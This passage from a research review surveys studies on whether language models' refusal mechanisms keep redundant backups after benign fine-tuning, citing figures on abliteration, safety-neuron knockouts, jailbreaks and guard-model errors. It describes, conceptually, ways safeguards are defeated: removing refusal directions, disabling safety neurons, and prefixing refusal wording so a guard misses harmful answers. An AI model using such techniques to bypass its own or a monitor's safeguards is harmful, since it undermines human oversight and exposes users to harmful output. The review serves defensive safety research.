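| Model | Harmful compliance under attack, original | After training | Harmless XSTest requests answered, original | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
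| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

After training, attacks succeed 1.6% of the time on average. Refusals of harmless requests rose sharply in Llama2-7B and not at all in Qwen2.5-14B, although with only 50 XSTest prompts a change of a few points means little. On Gemma2-9B, an attack that reverses the order of the words in the request still worked 21.5% of the time, far above that model's average.

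Four other defenses averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%. The closest was latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. Its average was 0.44 percentage points higher, which is not quite a statistically significant difference (p = 0.051). It did better on two of the five models.

These two defenses have almost equal attack scores but clearly different results under a knockout. After latent adversarial training, Llama3-8B answered no plain harmful requests and 2.0% of those in jailbreaks. When Coalson and Hong removed one averaged refusal direction, it answered 51.5%, while the fail-closed version answered none under the same knockout. A model can therefore do well against jailbreaks, as on a clean test, and still depend heavily on one direction.

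### Removing neurons during training

If these backups are real, they should also survive a different kind of knockout from the one used in training. Coalson and Hong tested this by disabling neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. In three of four original models, this raised harmful compliance to at least 85% while lowering accuracy on general tests by less than 8%. In the fail-closed versions, reaching the same level of compliance lowered accuracy by about 19%.

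In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identified the neurons whose activity differed most between matched harmful and harmless prompts. They switched these neurons off gradually during training, most important first, while teaching the model to prefer safe answers. At the end they switched all the neurons back on, so the model had both its old safety neurons and whatever had learned to replace them. The models resisted removal of the refusal direction, even though the training never involved removing a direction. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the trained Llama-3-8B scored 0.05 with the refusal direction removed, compared with 0.75 for the original model. The improvement was smaller for Llama-3.2-3B, whose score fell from 0.57 to 0.30.

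The controls show that removing safety neurons during training mattered. An attack that searched for and disabled safety neurons scored 0.71 on the original Gemma-2-2B and 0.23 on the trained model. The attack scored 0.52 on a model given the same training with no neurons removed, and 0.50 on one trained with random neurons removed. Extra safety training explains some of the improvement, but less than half.

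*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) similarly proposes randomly dropping attention heads during training. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), trains a model to refuse without relying on one fixed direction. It protected less well than fail-closed alignment in Coalson and Hong's tests. After they removed a freshly optimized direction, the DeepRefusal version of Llama3-8B complied with 37.5% of harmful requests, compared with 17% for fail-closed alignment.

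A customer could also build in backups while fine-tuning a model for another purpose. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of short texts, while also training them to refuse harmful requests with their current safety neurons disabled. They identified those neurons again every 200 steps. After training, an attack that disabled safety neurons made Llama-3.1-8B respond unsafely to 4% of harmful requests, compared with 89% without the defense. The rate was 29% when they identified the neurons only once, which suggests that the neurons responsible for safety change even during benign fine-tuning.

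Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack's success, but the proof has little bearing on redundancy. They assume that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability α and that exploiting any one is enough, which gives a success probability of 1 − (1 − α)ˢ. With α = 0.1, that probability is 65% for ten neurons and 41% for five. In this formula, each extra safety neuron makes the attack more likely to succeed. A backup should make the attack harder by forcing the attacker to defeat more than one neuron.

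### Longer refusals

Training on extended refusals needs no knockouts and takes less compute. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each giving a neutral overview of the topic, then refusing, then explaining the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three models on these and 5,711 harmless examples, removed the most damaging refusal direction they could find, and tested the models on 550 harmful questions.

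| Model | Refusal after removal, ordinary model | Refusal after removal, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The removal harmed these models in other ways. Llama-2's share of coherent responses fell from 100% to 89.1%, while the ordinary version stayed fully coherent. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about five points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal has become more entangled with the model's general abilities. Entanglement deters an attacker who wants a useful model, but it isn't a backup. The researchers considered only directions that left at least 70% of responses coherent, so they would have excluded a direction that ended refusal by badly damaging the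 model.

The high refusal rates could also mean that the knockout missed the refusal mechanism. The researchers estimated the direction from activations on the prompt, before the answer begins. At that point, an ordinary chat model is about to refuse, but a model trained on extended refusals is about to write an overview and may form the refusal later. To rule this out, researchers could estimate the direction just before the refusal sentence and repeat the test.

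### Varied openings and stable rank

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests why ordinary refusals depend so much on one direction. Each training update on a refusal pushes the model's final activation toward the vector that represents the opening token. If nearly every refusal opens with "I," nearly all of these updates push in the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with *stable rank*. Build a matrix M with one row per harmful prompt, each row being the activation on that prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts. Then

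sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ's are the singular values of M, largest first. Each σᵢ² is the part of the rows' total squared length that lies along one of several perpendicular directions. If these parts are 90, 5 and 5, the stable rank is 100/90, or about 1.1, even though the rows span three dimensions. If they are 25, 25, 25 and 25, the stable rank is 4.

In a matrix that marks which token opens each training refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening token. It is 1 if every refusal opens with "I," 16 if sixteen openings are equally common, and only 2 if half the refusals open with "I," however varied the rest are. A developer would therefore gain very little by adding a few unusual refusals to a large set of standard ones.

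To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1 to 16 openings, and stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. Using more openings raised the stable rank of the activations and reduced the loss of refusal when he removed the main direction.

This evidence comes from one small model and a few dozen prompts, and Labunets did not test removing several directions. Stable rank also doesn't measure redundancy. Suppose two perpendicular signals are equally strong on every harmful prompt. All the rows then point the same way, so the stable rank is 1, whether the model needs both signals to refuse or either one is enough. Refusal cones have as many as five dimensions, yet removing one well-chosen direction can still stop the model from refusing. A high stable rank makes a backup more plausible, but a knockout is needed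 to confirm it.

### Whether the backups survive later fine-tuning

No published study appears to have taken a model with verified backups, fine-tuned it on unrelated data and repeated the knockouts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude attacks by fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues test their models after the fine-tuning that built the backups, but not after any later fine-tuning. Coalson and Hong show that several directions from earlier rounds still cause refusal in the final model, but every round in between also trained the model to refuse, which benign fine-tuning doesn't do.

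The models described earlier that learned safety through training on internal probes lost it after 400 harmless conversations, which is some reason for pessimism. But this is weak evidence about whether a backup could disappear unnoticed, because the training method was different and the loss was visible on an ordinary test.

The nearest experiment tested the reverse, whether fine-tuning restores a behavior that has been removed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) started with models whose refusal the researchers had removed by editing the weights. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset restored much of it, though they estimated that only about 0.1% of the examples contained an explicit refusal. Reinforcement learning left the edit's effect in place. According to the paper's subtitle, behavior recovered "without weight-edit reversal," which suggests that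 the models learned to refuse through a different mechanism. Since fine-tuning can apparently create new refusal pathways, anyone testing whether a backup survives it should first check the training data for refusals.

Researchers could start with the two Llama3-8B models from the ten-round experiment. They could give both the same short benign fine-tunes, keep the versions that still refuse nearly every plain request, and then remove the original ten directions and search for a new one. The cumulative model's baselines for these two tests are 1% and 17% of requests answered. If fine-tuning raised the first to 10%, the model would answer about 20 of 200 requests instead of 2, which would be easy to detect. The latest-only model would serve as a comparison without independent backups.

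The experiment would also take fairly little work and compute. Coalson and Hong's code is public, and they estimate that their whole project took 5,200 GPU hours. About 80% of that went to generating jailbreaks, which this experiment doesn't need, and only about 6%, or roughly 300 hours, went to training all of their models.

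## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

If benign fine-tuning can remove a backup, something inside the model must change while its refusals stay the same. Several research groups have compared models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Most wanted to explain visible failures of refusal, so much of their evidence comes from models whose failures any clean test would catch. But some of the fine-tuned models scored nearly the same as before, and these are the closest cases to a hidden loss.

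### A frozen probe on 138 fine-tuned models

When a fine-tuned model answers a harmful request, it may no longer recognize the request as harmful, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. A refusal rate can't distinguish the two. Cao and colleagues tried to do so with the 138 fine-tuned models described earlier.

They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. For each layer of each original model, they fitted a probe to 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested it on 288 more of each. They then applied that probe, unchanged, to the model's fine-tuned versions. This *frozen probe* shows whether information about harm is still in the activations in its original form, whereas a new probe fitted to each version would have shown only that the information was still somewhere in them.

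The researchers read the activations at the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed all of it, and at the last token of the fixed text that follows, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

In the original models the probes were almost perfect at both places, so counting their mistakes would have missed most changes. Cao and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

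d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) ÷ spread of scores within each group

They defined *retention* as d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original. For example, if the means are 10 and 0 and the spread is 2, d′ is 5. If fine-tuning shrinks the gap between the means to 5.3 and widens the spread to 2.6, d′ falls to about 2 and retention is 0.41.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the token just before the answer, however, median retention was 0.38 in the 84 models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points and 0.87 in the other 54. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place. In the models with weakened refusal, the original probe's cutoff missed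 a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

This is consistent with several detectors feeding one output. Fine-tuning seems to leave the recognition of harm mostly intact but weaken its connection to refusal. However, the result doesn't show that every detector survived. Cao and colleagues stress that a probe shows what information a model carries, which may differ from what it uses. Weng's team could also read harm from the activations of base models, even though base models refuse much less reliably than chat models. A detector could therefore lose its connection to refusal without changing the probe's reading at the end of the request.

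The near-perfect retention there also depended partly on which requests were used in the test. The probes were weaker on requests from other collections, even in the original models. With those requests, median retention at the end of the request was 0.84 where refusal had weakened.

### Models whose scores barely moved

Five versions of Gemma-3-12B come closest to showing a hidden loss. Their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points, but they retained only 42% to 50% of the original separation just before the answer.

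An eight-point rise is large for this model because it more than doubles the rate of compliance with harmful requests, from 7.3% in the original to 15.3% in the worst of the five. The best of the five complied with 9.7%, or 28 of the 288 requests, compared with 21 for the original. A difference that small could easily have disappeared with another set of requests. A developer who looked only at the clean score would have little reason to worry about the best of the five, even though it had lost at least half of its separation just before the answer.

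Other models had steadier scores and smaller internal changes. Qwen3-8B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before training on medical questions and 1.4% to 3.8% afterward, while its retention fell to between 0.62 and 0.77. One version of Ministral-8B trained on mathematics complied with 24.3% of harmful requests, the same as the original, and had a retention of about 0.70.

These smaller drops may have nothing to do with safety. Fine-tuning trains a model to begin its answers differently, so it is bound to change the model's activations at the token where answers begin. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues fitted another frozen probe to detect whether a request was unusually long. Just before the answer, this probe's retention fell in every fine-tuned model, to a median of 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened. The Qwen and Ministral figures are close to 0.72.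 The five Gemma figures are below both medians, but the medians cover all eight models, and a fair comparison would use the length probe's retention in those five alone.

The harm probe followed refusal more closely than the length probe. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention on the harm probe than every version without it. The length probe separated the two groups in only two models. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a frozen probe's reading next to the refusal rate. The reading needs only one pass through the model per request and no judge. But developers couldn't use a single cutoff for every model. Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 when its harmful compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points, almost the same range as Qwen3-8B after medical training, when compliance had hardly changed.

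Part of the drop also reflects a change in how the model stores the information. When Cao and colleagues fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models, median retention before the answer rose from 0.38 to 0.67 where refusal had weakened, and from 0.87 to 0.95 where it had held.

### What a weaker signal could mean for redundancy

Individual requests show more clearly how a score can miss an internal change. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that a weakened model complied with had moved to a median of 0.39 just before the answer. Those it still refused had moved to 0.62, more than a third of the way toward harmless, but a clean test counts them as unchanged.

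After training on Alpaca, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B still declined to explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, but the request's position fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model gave a warning where it might have given a stock refusal before. The position of another request, about stealing personal information, stayed at 0.99.

Does a weaker signal mean less redundancy? In the earlier example, three detectors each add 2 to a late refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 3. If fine-tuning lowers the total from 6 to 4, it might have destroyed one detector or weakened all three by a third.

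| State of the detectors | Total | Total with one more working detector disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 (refuses) |
| One destroyed: 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 (complies) |
| All weakened: 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 4 | 2.67 (complies) |

Both fine-tuned models still refuse, and a late probe would give the same reading for both. Both have lost their functional redundancy, although only one has lost a detector. If the model needed a total of only 1 to refuse, neither would have lost that redundancy. The drop in the Gemma models could therefore be a hidden loss of redundancy, but the probe isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show how much signal a refusal needs or how many components supply it.

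### The first 25 steps

Cao and colleagues also checked 40 of their runs partway through training. The table shows the medians for the 22 that ended with weakened refusal.

| Training steps | Retention just before the answer | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 25 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 22 |

After 25 steps (200 training examples), nearly all the internal change had happened, but less than half of the rise in compliance had. In the 18 runs where the model kept refusing, retention had settled at about 0.84 by the same point.

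The internal signal can therefore change faster than the score, as a hidden loss would require. But a rise of 9 points is still visible on a clean test, so the runs at step 25 aren't examples of hidden loss. Tests after 5 or 10 steps might find a model whose signal has already fallen but which still refuses as often as before.

The table also shows the probe's limits. Between steps 25 and 50, the rise in compliance doubled while retention hardly changed, so something the probe didn't measure must have contributed to the extra harmful answers.

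### How sensitive refusal is to further training

A backup should make refusal less sensitive to damage, so another approach is to ask how much refusal would suffer if the weights changed a little more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* estimated this with *Fisher information*. For each harmful prompt, the researchers computed a gradient g, which lists how much the log-probability of a refusal changes as each weight changes. Averaging the products ggᵀ over prompts gives a matrix F. If the weights then change by a small amount Δθ, the model's behavior on those prompts shifts by about

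½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The largest eigenvalue of F, written λ, is the sensitivity in the worst direction. A step of length α in that direction shifts behavior by ½λα².

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, which brought harmful compliance to 0%. They then trained all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, and harmful compliance rose to 59.6%. In the output weights of the last MLP, λ for refusal rose 11.2-fold, so a further weight change only 30% as large as before would shift refusals by the same amount. The middle layers became less sensitive. A second copy of the model was trained on science questions and then on the same 100 examples. Its last layer became only 1.2 times as sensitive on the science questions.

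The paper's explanation is that refusal depends on a narrow route through the last layers, and that benign training makes this route fragile. Such a route would be a single point of failure, like the shared output in the detector example.

However, some of the 11.2-fold rise may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The researchers computed g for a fixed refusal, and this gradient grows as the refusal becomes less likely. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, the gradient with respect to the refusal score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and its square grows 100-fold. A model that has started to comply would look more sensitive for this reason alone. The science model still answered 77.4% of its questions correctly, so the effect would have been smaller there. The effect doesn't explain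 why the middle layers changed in the opposite direction.

To warn of hidden loss, a measurement must come from a model that still refuses harmful requests. The same study trained some suitable models using LoRA, a lighter method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B that started at 0% harmful compliance, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised compliance to 0.1%, while training on 5,000 raised it to 21.2%. The model trained on 100 examples could have lost a backup, but nobody has reported a knockout that would reveal it.

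### Swapping activations between the two models

The researchers then tested causes directly with activation patching, this time between models. They ran the original and the fine-tuned Llama on the same harmful prompt, copied one layer's activation from one model into the other just before the answer, and measured how much of the difference in refusal margin this transferred. Copying the original's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the other direction removed the original's margin and made compliance more likely than refusal.

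*When Safety Routing Breaks* takes this as evidence that the last layer is the main cause of the failure, but the inference is weak. A model computes its next word in one final step that depends almost entirely on the last layer's activation, so swapping that activation would restore almost the full margin wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

Other evidence suggests that the change begins earlier. In the eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, versions with weakened refusal began to diverge from versions with intact refusal between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. The difference was visible by the halfway point in five of them.

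The damage was easy to undo. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% in models trained on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough in those trained on 5,000. In the version of Llama with the most safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. Since an apology can't teach a model what is harmful, the researchers conclude that its knowledge of harm had survived. They tested recovery only by measuring refusals and general ability, so their results don't show whether the repaired models had as many routes to refusal as before.

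### Cone drift and concentration

Asif and Amiri (2026) came closer to measuring redundancy itself. In *RefusalGuard*, they examined how fine-tuning affects the refusal cones that Wollschläger's team had found.

Their measure of *cone drift* compares the cone's directions before and after training. If B₀ and B are matrices whose columns are k perpendicular unit arrows spanning the original and the new cone, then

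drift = 1 − (1/k) × (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀB)

The singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces. If one of two directions stays fixed and the other turns by 60 degrees, the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the drift is 0.25. During 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, drift rose steadily from 0 to 0.31, and harmful compliance rose with it from 7% to 41%. Among the five layers measured, drift was largest at layer 16 of 32, which is further evidence that the damage is not all in the last layer.

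They also measured whether harmful prompts activated the cone's directions evenly. If zⱼ is the extent of an activation along direction j, its share is pⱼ = |zⱼ| ÷ Σ|zᵢ|, and the *coordinate entropy* is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

With four directions, H is 1.386 when the shares are equal and 0 when one direction has the entire share. Asif and Amiri report that H fell from 1.384 to 1.252, while the average share of the strongest direction rose from 0.31 to 0.53. They conclude that refusal had come to rely on fewer directions and had become brittle.

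This would be the most direct sign yet of lost redundancy if each direction could back up the others, but the published figures can't all be right. When one of four directions has a share of 0.53, entropy can be at most 1.21, which occurs when the other three split the rest equally. Averaging over prompts can't raise that limit, yet the reported value is 1.252. The original model's figures also slightly exceed their limit.

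The measure has a more basic weakness, because it depends on which arrows the researchers choose to describe the space. An activation that lies entirely along one of two arrows has an entropy of 0. If they turn both arrows by 45 degrees, the same activation has equal shares along each, and its entropy rises to 0.69 even though the model hasn't changed. As the refusal cones showed, a model may also need several directions at once, and then spreading activation across them doesn't create a backup.

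The paper's main experiments deliberately used ten harmful examples, so they provide little evidence about benign fine-tuning. Separate experiments used mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedQA) and general instructions (OpenOrca). The ranges in the table cover three collections of harmful requests.

| Training data | Model | Harmful compliance, ordinary fine-tuning | With RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
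| 10 harmful examples | Five models | 67.5–79.0% | 0.8–6.7% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 39.0–46.0% | 5.0–7.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% |
| OpenOrca | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% |

Asif and Amiri don't say which data they used in the runs where they measured the 0.31 drift and the entropy, so those results may describe harmful fine-tuning. Their benign results also conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, whose versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K or MedQA complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Differences in training or scoring might explain the gap, but in either case the losses Asif and Amiri report were open rather than hidden.

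The last column shows their remedy, RefusalGuard, which keeps the model's weights fixed, trains small edits to its activations, and penalizes any part of an edit that lies within the original cone. This kept harmful compliance low but reduced Llama's accuracy on the three benign tasks by 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

This remedy could reduce redundancy as a side effect. The penalty protects the refusal directions that the researchers found and pushes all other changes into the rest of activation space. If a backup uses directions outside the cone, training could damage it while the main pathway keeps the score high. Nobody has tested this, but developers who use such a method have a particular reason to check for hidden losses.

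### Fine-tuning the guard as well

Many companies add a *guard model*, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the chat model. The guard is a second channel in the engineering sense. If it fails while the chat model still refuses, an end-to-end test will usually pass.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They reasoned that companies adapt guards to fields such as medicine or law, just as they adapt chat models. The result was clearest for WildGuard, whose failure rate on four collections of harmful requests rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by another guard model.

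The most dramatic result is less convincing. Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before training and none afterwards, but the test had only 20 prompts, and software counted refusals by looking for set phrases. All 20 responses after training were ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying. The measured distance between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, which suggests that the training run had broken the model altogether. Phrase matching is also a poor test for guard models, because many of them are built to label a request safe or unsafe rather than to refuse it. LlamaGuard-3 was counted as refusing only 5% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning and 15% afterwards.

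WildGuard's activations showed a pattern similar to that in chat models. A measure of how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while refusals in the 20-prompt test fell from 35% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues infer that training left the separation intact but damaged how the model makes decisions from its activations.

If a company trains a chat model and its guard on the same examples, that dataset could weaken both channels, which would be a common-cause failure. But the guard is easier to proof-test than a backup pathway inside the chat model, because it is a separate program. A developer can send it harmful requests directly and check its labels.

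### Repairs that may restore only the score

Developers who discover that fine-tuning has weakened refusal can try to restore it without retraining. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do this with the original model's refusal direction, r₁. They edit a layer's weights so that its output h becomes

h′ = h + βr₁, where β = α r₁ᵀΠh

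The matrix Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit therefore amplifies whatever refusal signal the layer still produces on harmful requests and has little effect on other requests.

They tested the repair on public versions of Llama 2 that other developers had trained for medicine, law and finance. None of these models answered any of 100 plain harmful requests, even before the repair. The GCG attack described earlier still worked much of the time.

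| Version of Llama 2 | Plain requests answered | GCG success before repair | GCG success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 31% | 6% |
| Law | 0% | 66% | 43% |
| Finance | 0% | 62% | 47% |

The medical version is one of the few models with a perfect clean score that researchers have looked inside. In response to harmful prompts, its layer 13 wrote roughly a quarter less along the refusal direction than the same layer in the original Llama 2. Almost all of this drop came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to layer 13's own weights. This would happen if some of the detectors in those earlier layers had weakened or failed.

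The fine-tuned model answered 0% of requests in the clean test, which is the lowest possible score, so fine-tuning can't have made that score worse. The internal signal did get weaker, and strengthening it made the attack much less effective, which is causal evidence that the signal mattered. This doesn't yet show a hidden loss of redundancy, for two reasons. The table compares fine-tuned and repaired models, so it doesn't show how often GCG worked on the original Llama 2. And an attack that weakens refusal in several ways at once can't show whether one particular backup has been lost.

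The repair could hide such a loss. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered the late signal in the three-detector model from 6 to 2, so the model complies, and a repair then triples the remaining signal. The signal is 6 again, and the model passes every clean test.

| Detectors after fine-tuning | Detectors after repair | Total after repair | Total with one working detector disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 (complies) |
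| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 (refuses) |

If fine-tuning weakened all three detectors equally, the repair restores the redundancy along with the score. If it destroyed two of them, the repaired model matches the original's score and late-layer signal but depends on a single detector. A frozen probe in the late layers would give the same reading in both cases. Chhabra and colleagues tested their repaired models against several jailbreaks, which is a harder test than plain requests, but they report no knockouts of individual components. The ten safety examples that restored refusal in Llama raise the same question of whether the redundancy also returned.

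### Matched knockouts before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have run the same knockouts before and after benign fine-tuning on a model whose clean score stayed the same. So a hidden loss of redundancy is a plausible reading of the evidence, but nobody has demonstrated one.

The nearest attempt is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Besides the benign fine-tuning described earlier, it separately tested removing the refusal direction from its specially trained models. It doesn't appear to have combined the two, and there would have been little left to measure because fine-tuning had already destroyed the new safety behavior. The checkpoint comparison in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* doesn't fill the gap either, because it didn't test later fine-tuning.

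The missing comparison would take little time or computing power. Cao and colleagues have published their code, probes and results for every model, and fine-tuning and testing even their 30-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour on one processor. The version of Gemma-3-12B that complied with 9.7% of harmful requests would be a good place to start. Removing its whole refusal direction would probably be too coarse a test, since most released models stop refusing without theirs even before fine-tuning. Researchers would need to disable smaller parts, either individual heads or groups of neurons, that the original Gemma can lose and still refuse harmful requests.

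## How far refusal scores can be trusted after fine-tuning

The matched knockout comparison starts from two models with the same clean score. That score has measurement errors, and their size determines how small a change a clean test can rule out.

### Repeating the same fine-tune

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a refusal score varies when nothing important about the training changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two similar datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, without any safety-related questions. They ran each fine-tune five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance choices made during training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They also did extra runs that trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions,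 for a total of 150 saved models, and tested them all on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

Fine-tuning on the original answers always raised harmful compliance substantially, but the size of the increase was uncertain. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of requests after four passes through Dolly with one seed and 82% with another.

Some of the spread came from the test itself. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user in one test and produced xenophobic abuse in another.

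Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers raised harmful compliance much less than fine-tuning it on new content, so the new content did more damage than the training process. A copy trained on its own answers would therefore be a good control in a knockout experiment, since it goes through the same procedure but learns little that is new.

Models also refuse inconsistently without further fine-tuning. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four released chat models 20 times each, and a judge model labeled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, because of small hardware rounding differences and inconsistent judging. Instability also depends on the choice of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's responses were highly unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted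 text but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

### A guard that misread Korean and Swahili

Repetition reduces random error. It doesn't help if the judge reads a fine-tuned model's answers differently from the original's.

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) looked for this problem in Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with three seeds on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent the fine-tuned model 291 harmful requests in each of these languages and in Swahili, and used the guard model Qwen3Guard to flag unsafe answers. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with changes in percentage points.

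| Language | Harmful requests: answers flagged before | Change in flagged answers | Change in refusals | Harmless requests: change in flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | −5.3 | +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | −10.3 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | −8.1 | +7.5 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 | −9.3 | +2.5 |

The team labeled 30 answers in each language without seeing the guard's verdicts, and required the guard to match at least 80% of their labels. The guard passed in English and Chinese, just passed in Korean with 24 of 30, and failed in Swahili. Three other judges did worse in Korean, matching 18, 20 and 22 labels.

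Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the seeds without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings showed increases in unsafe answers of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 points in the guard's ratings. One of the researchers read smaller samples and found no statistically significant increase. The damage in Korean was probably real, but the guard's ratings overstated it.

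In Chinese, flags rose more on harmless requests than on harmful ones, so the apparent loss of safety there could come entirely from the guard. This check is loose because the harmless requests, taken from XSTest, sound dangerous, and a model that refuses fewer of them gives the guard more answers to flag.

In Swahili, the guard seems to err in the opposite direction. It flagged almost the same share of answers before and after fine-tuning, even though refusals fell by 9.3 points. The researchers then machine-translated the unflagged answers into English and ran the guard on them. Across both passes, it flagged 17.9% of answers before fine-tuning and 25.1% to 29.2% after. Nobody checked the translations, and a second pass can only add flags, but the result suggests that the guard had missed harmful answers in Swahili. A developer who relied on the guard would overestimate the damage in Korean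 and could miss it in Swahili.

### Refusal wording that hides a harmful answer

A few words of refusal can also make a guard misjudge a harmful answer. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers and left the rest of each answer unchanged. WildGuard had correctly flagged 67.4% of the originals. Adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" changed its verdict to harmless on 37.7% of all the answers, more than half of those it had flagged. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, together changed its verdict on 0.7%.

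A likely reason is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful," and a guard can learn from such data that refusal wording means safety. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations and redirections, changed their verdicts on only about 5% of answers when any of three refusal sentences was added, hardly more than with the controls. The figure for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was 6.0%.

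A fine-tuned model that apologizes and then answers anyway could therefore get a good safety score. Conversely, a guard may start to flag harmless answers if fine-tuning removes their stock apologies. This might explain part of the exaggeration in Korean, but nobody has tested it. Nikkumbh and colleagues raise a related doubt about one of their own repairs, which mixed refusals into the training data. Some of its apparent benefit could come from the guard's response to refusal phrases.

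WildGuard also separately labels whether a response is a refusal, and this label has its own problems. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) used it on 150 safety-trained models and found that jailbreak prompts avoided a refusal 52.8% of the time. That estimate fell to 27.8% after a manual audit of the labels.

### Models that can no longer answer

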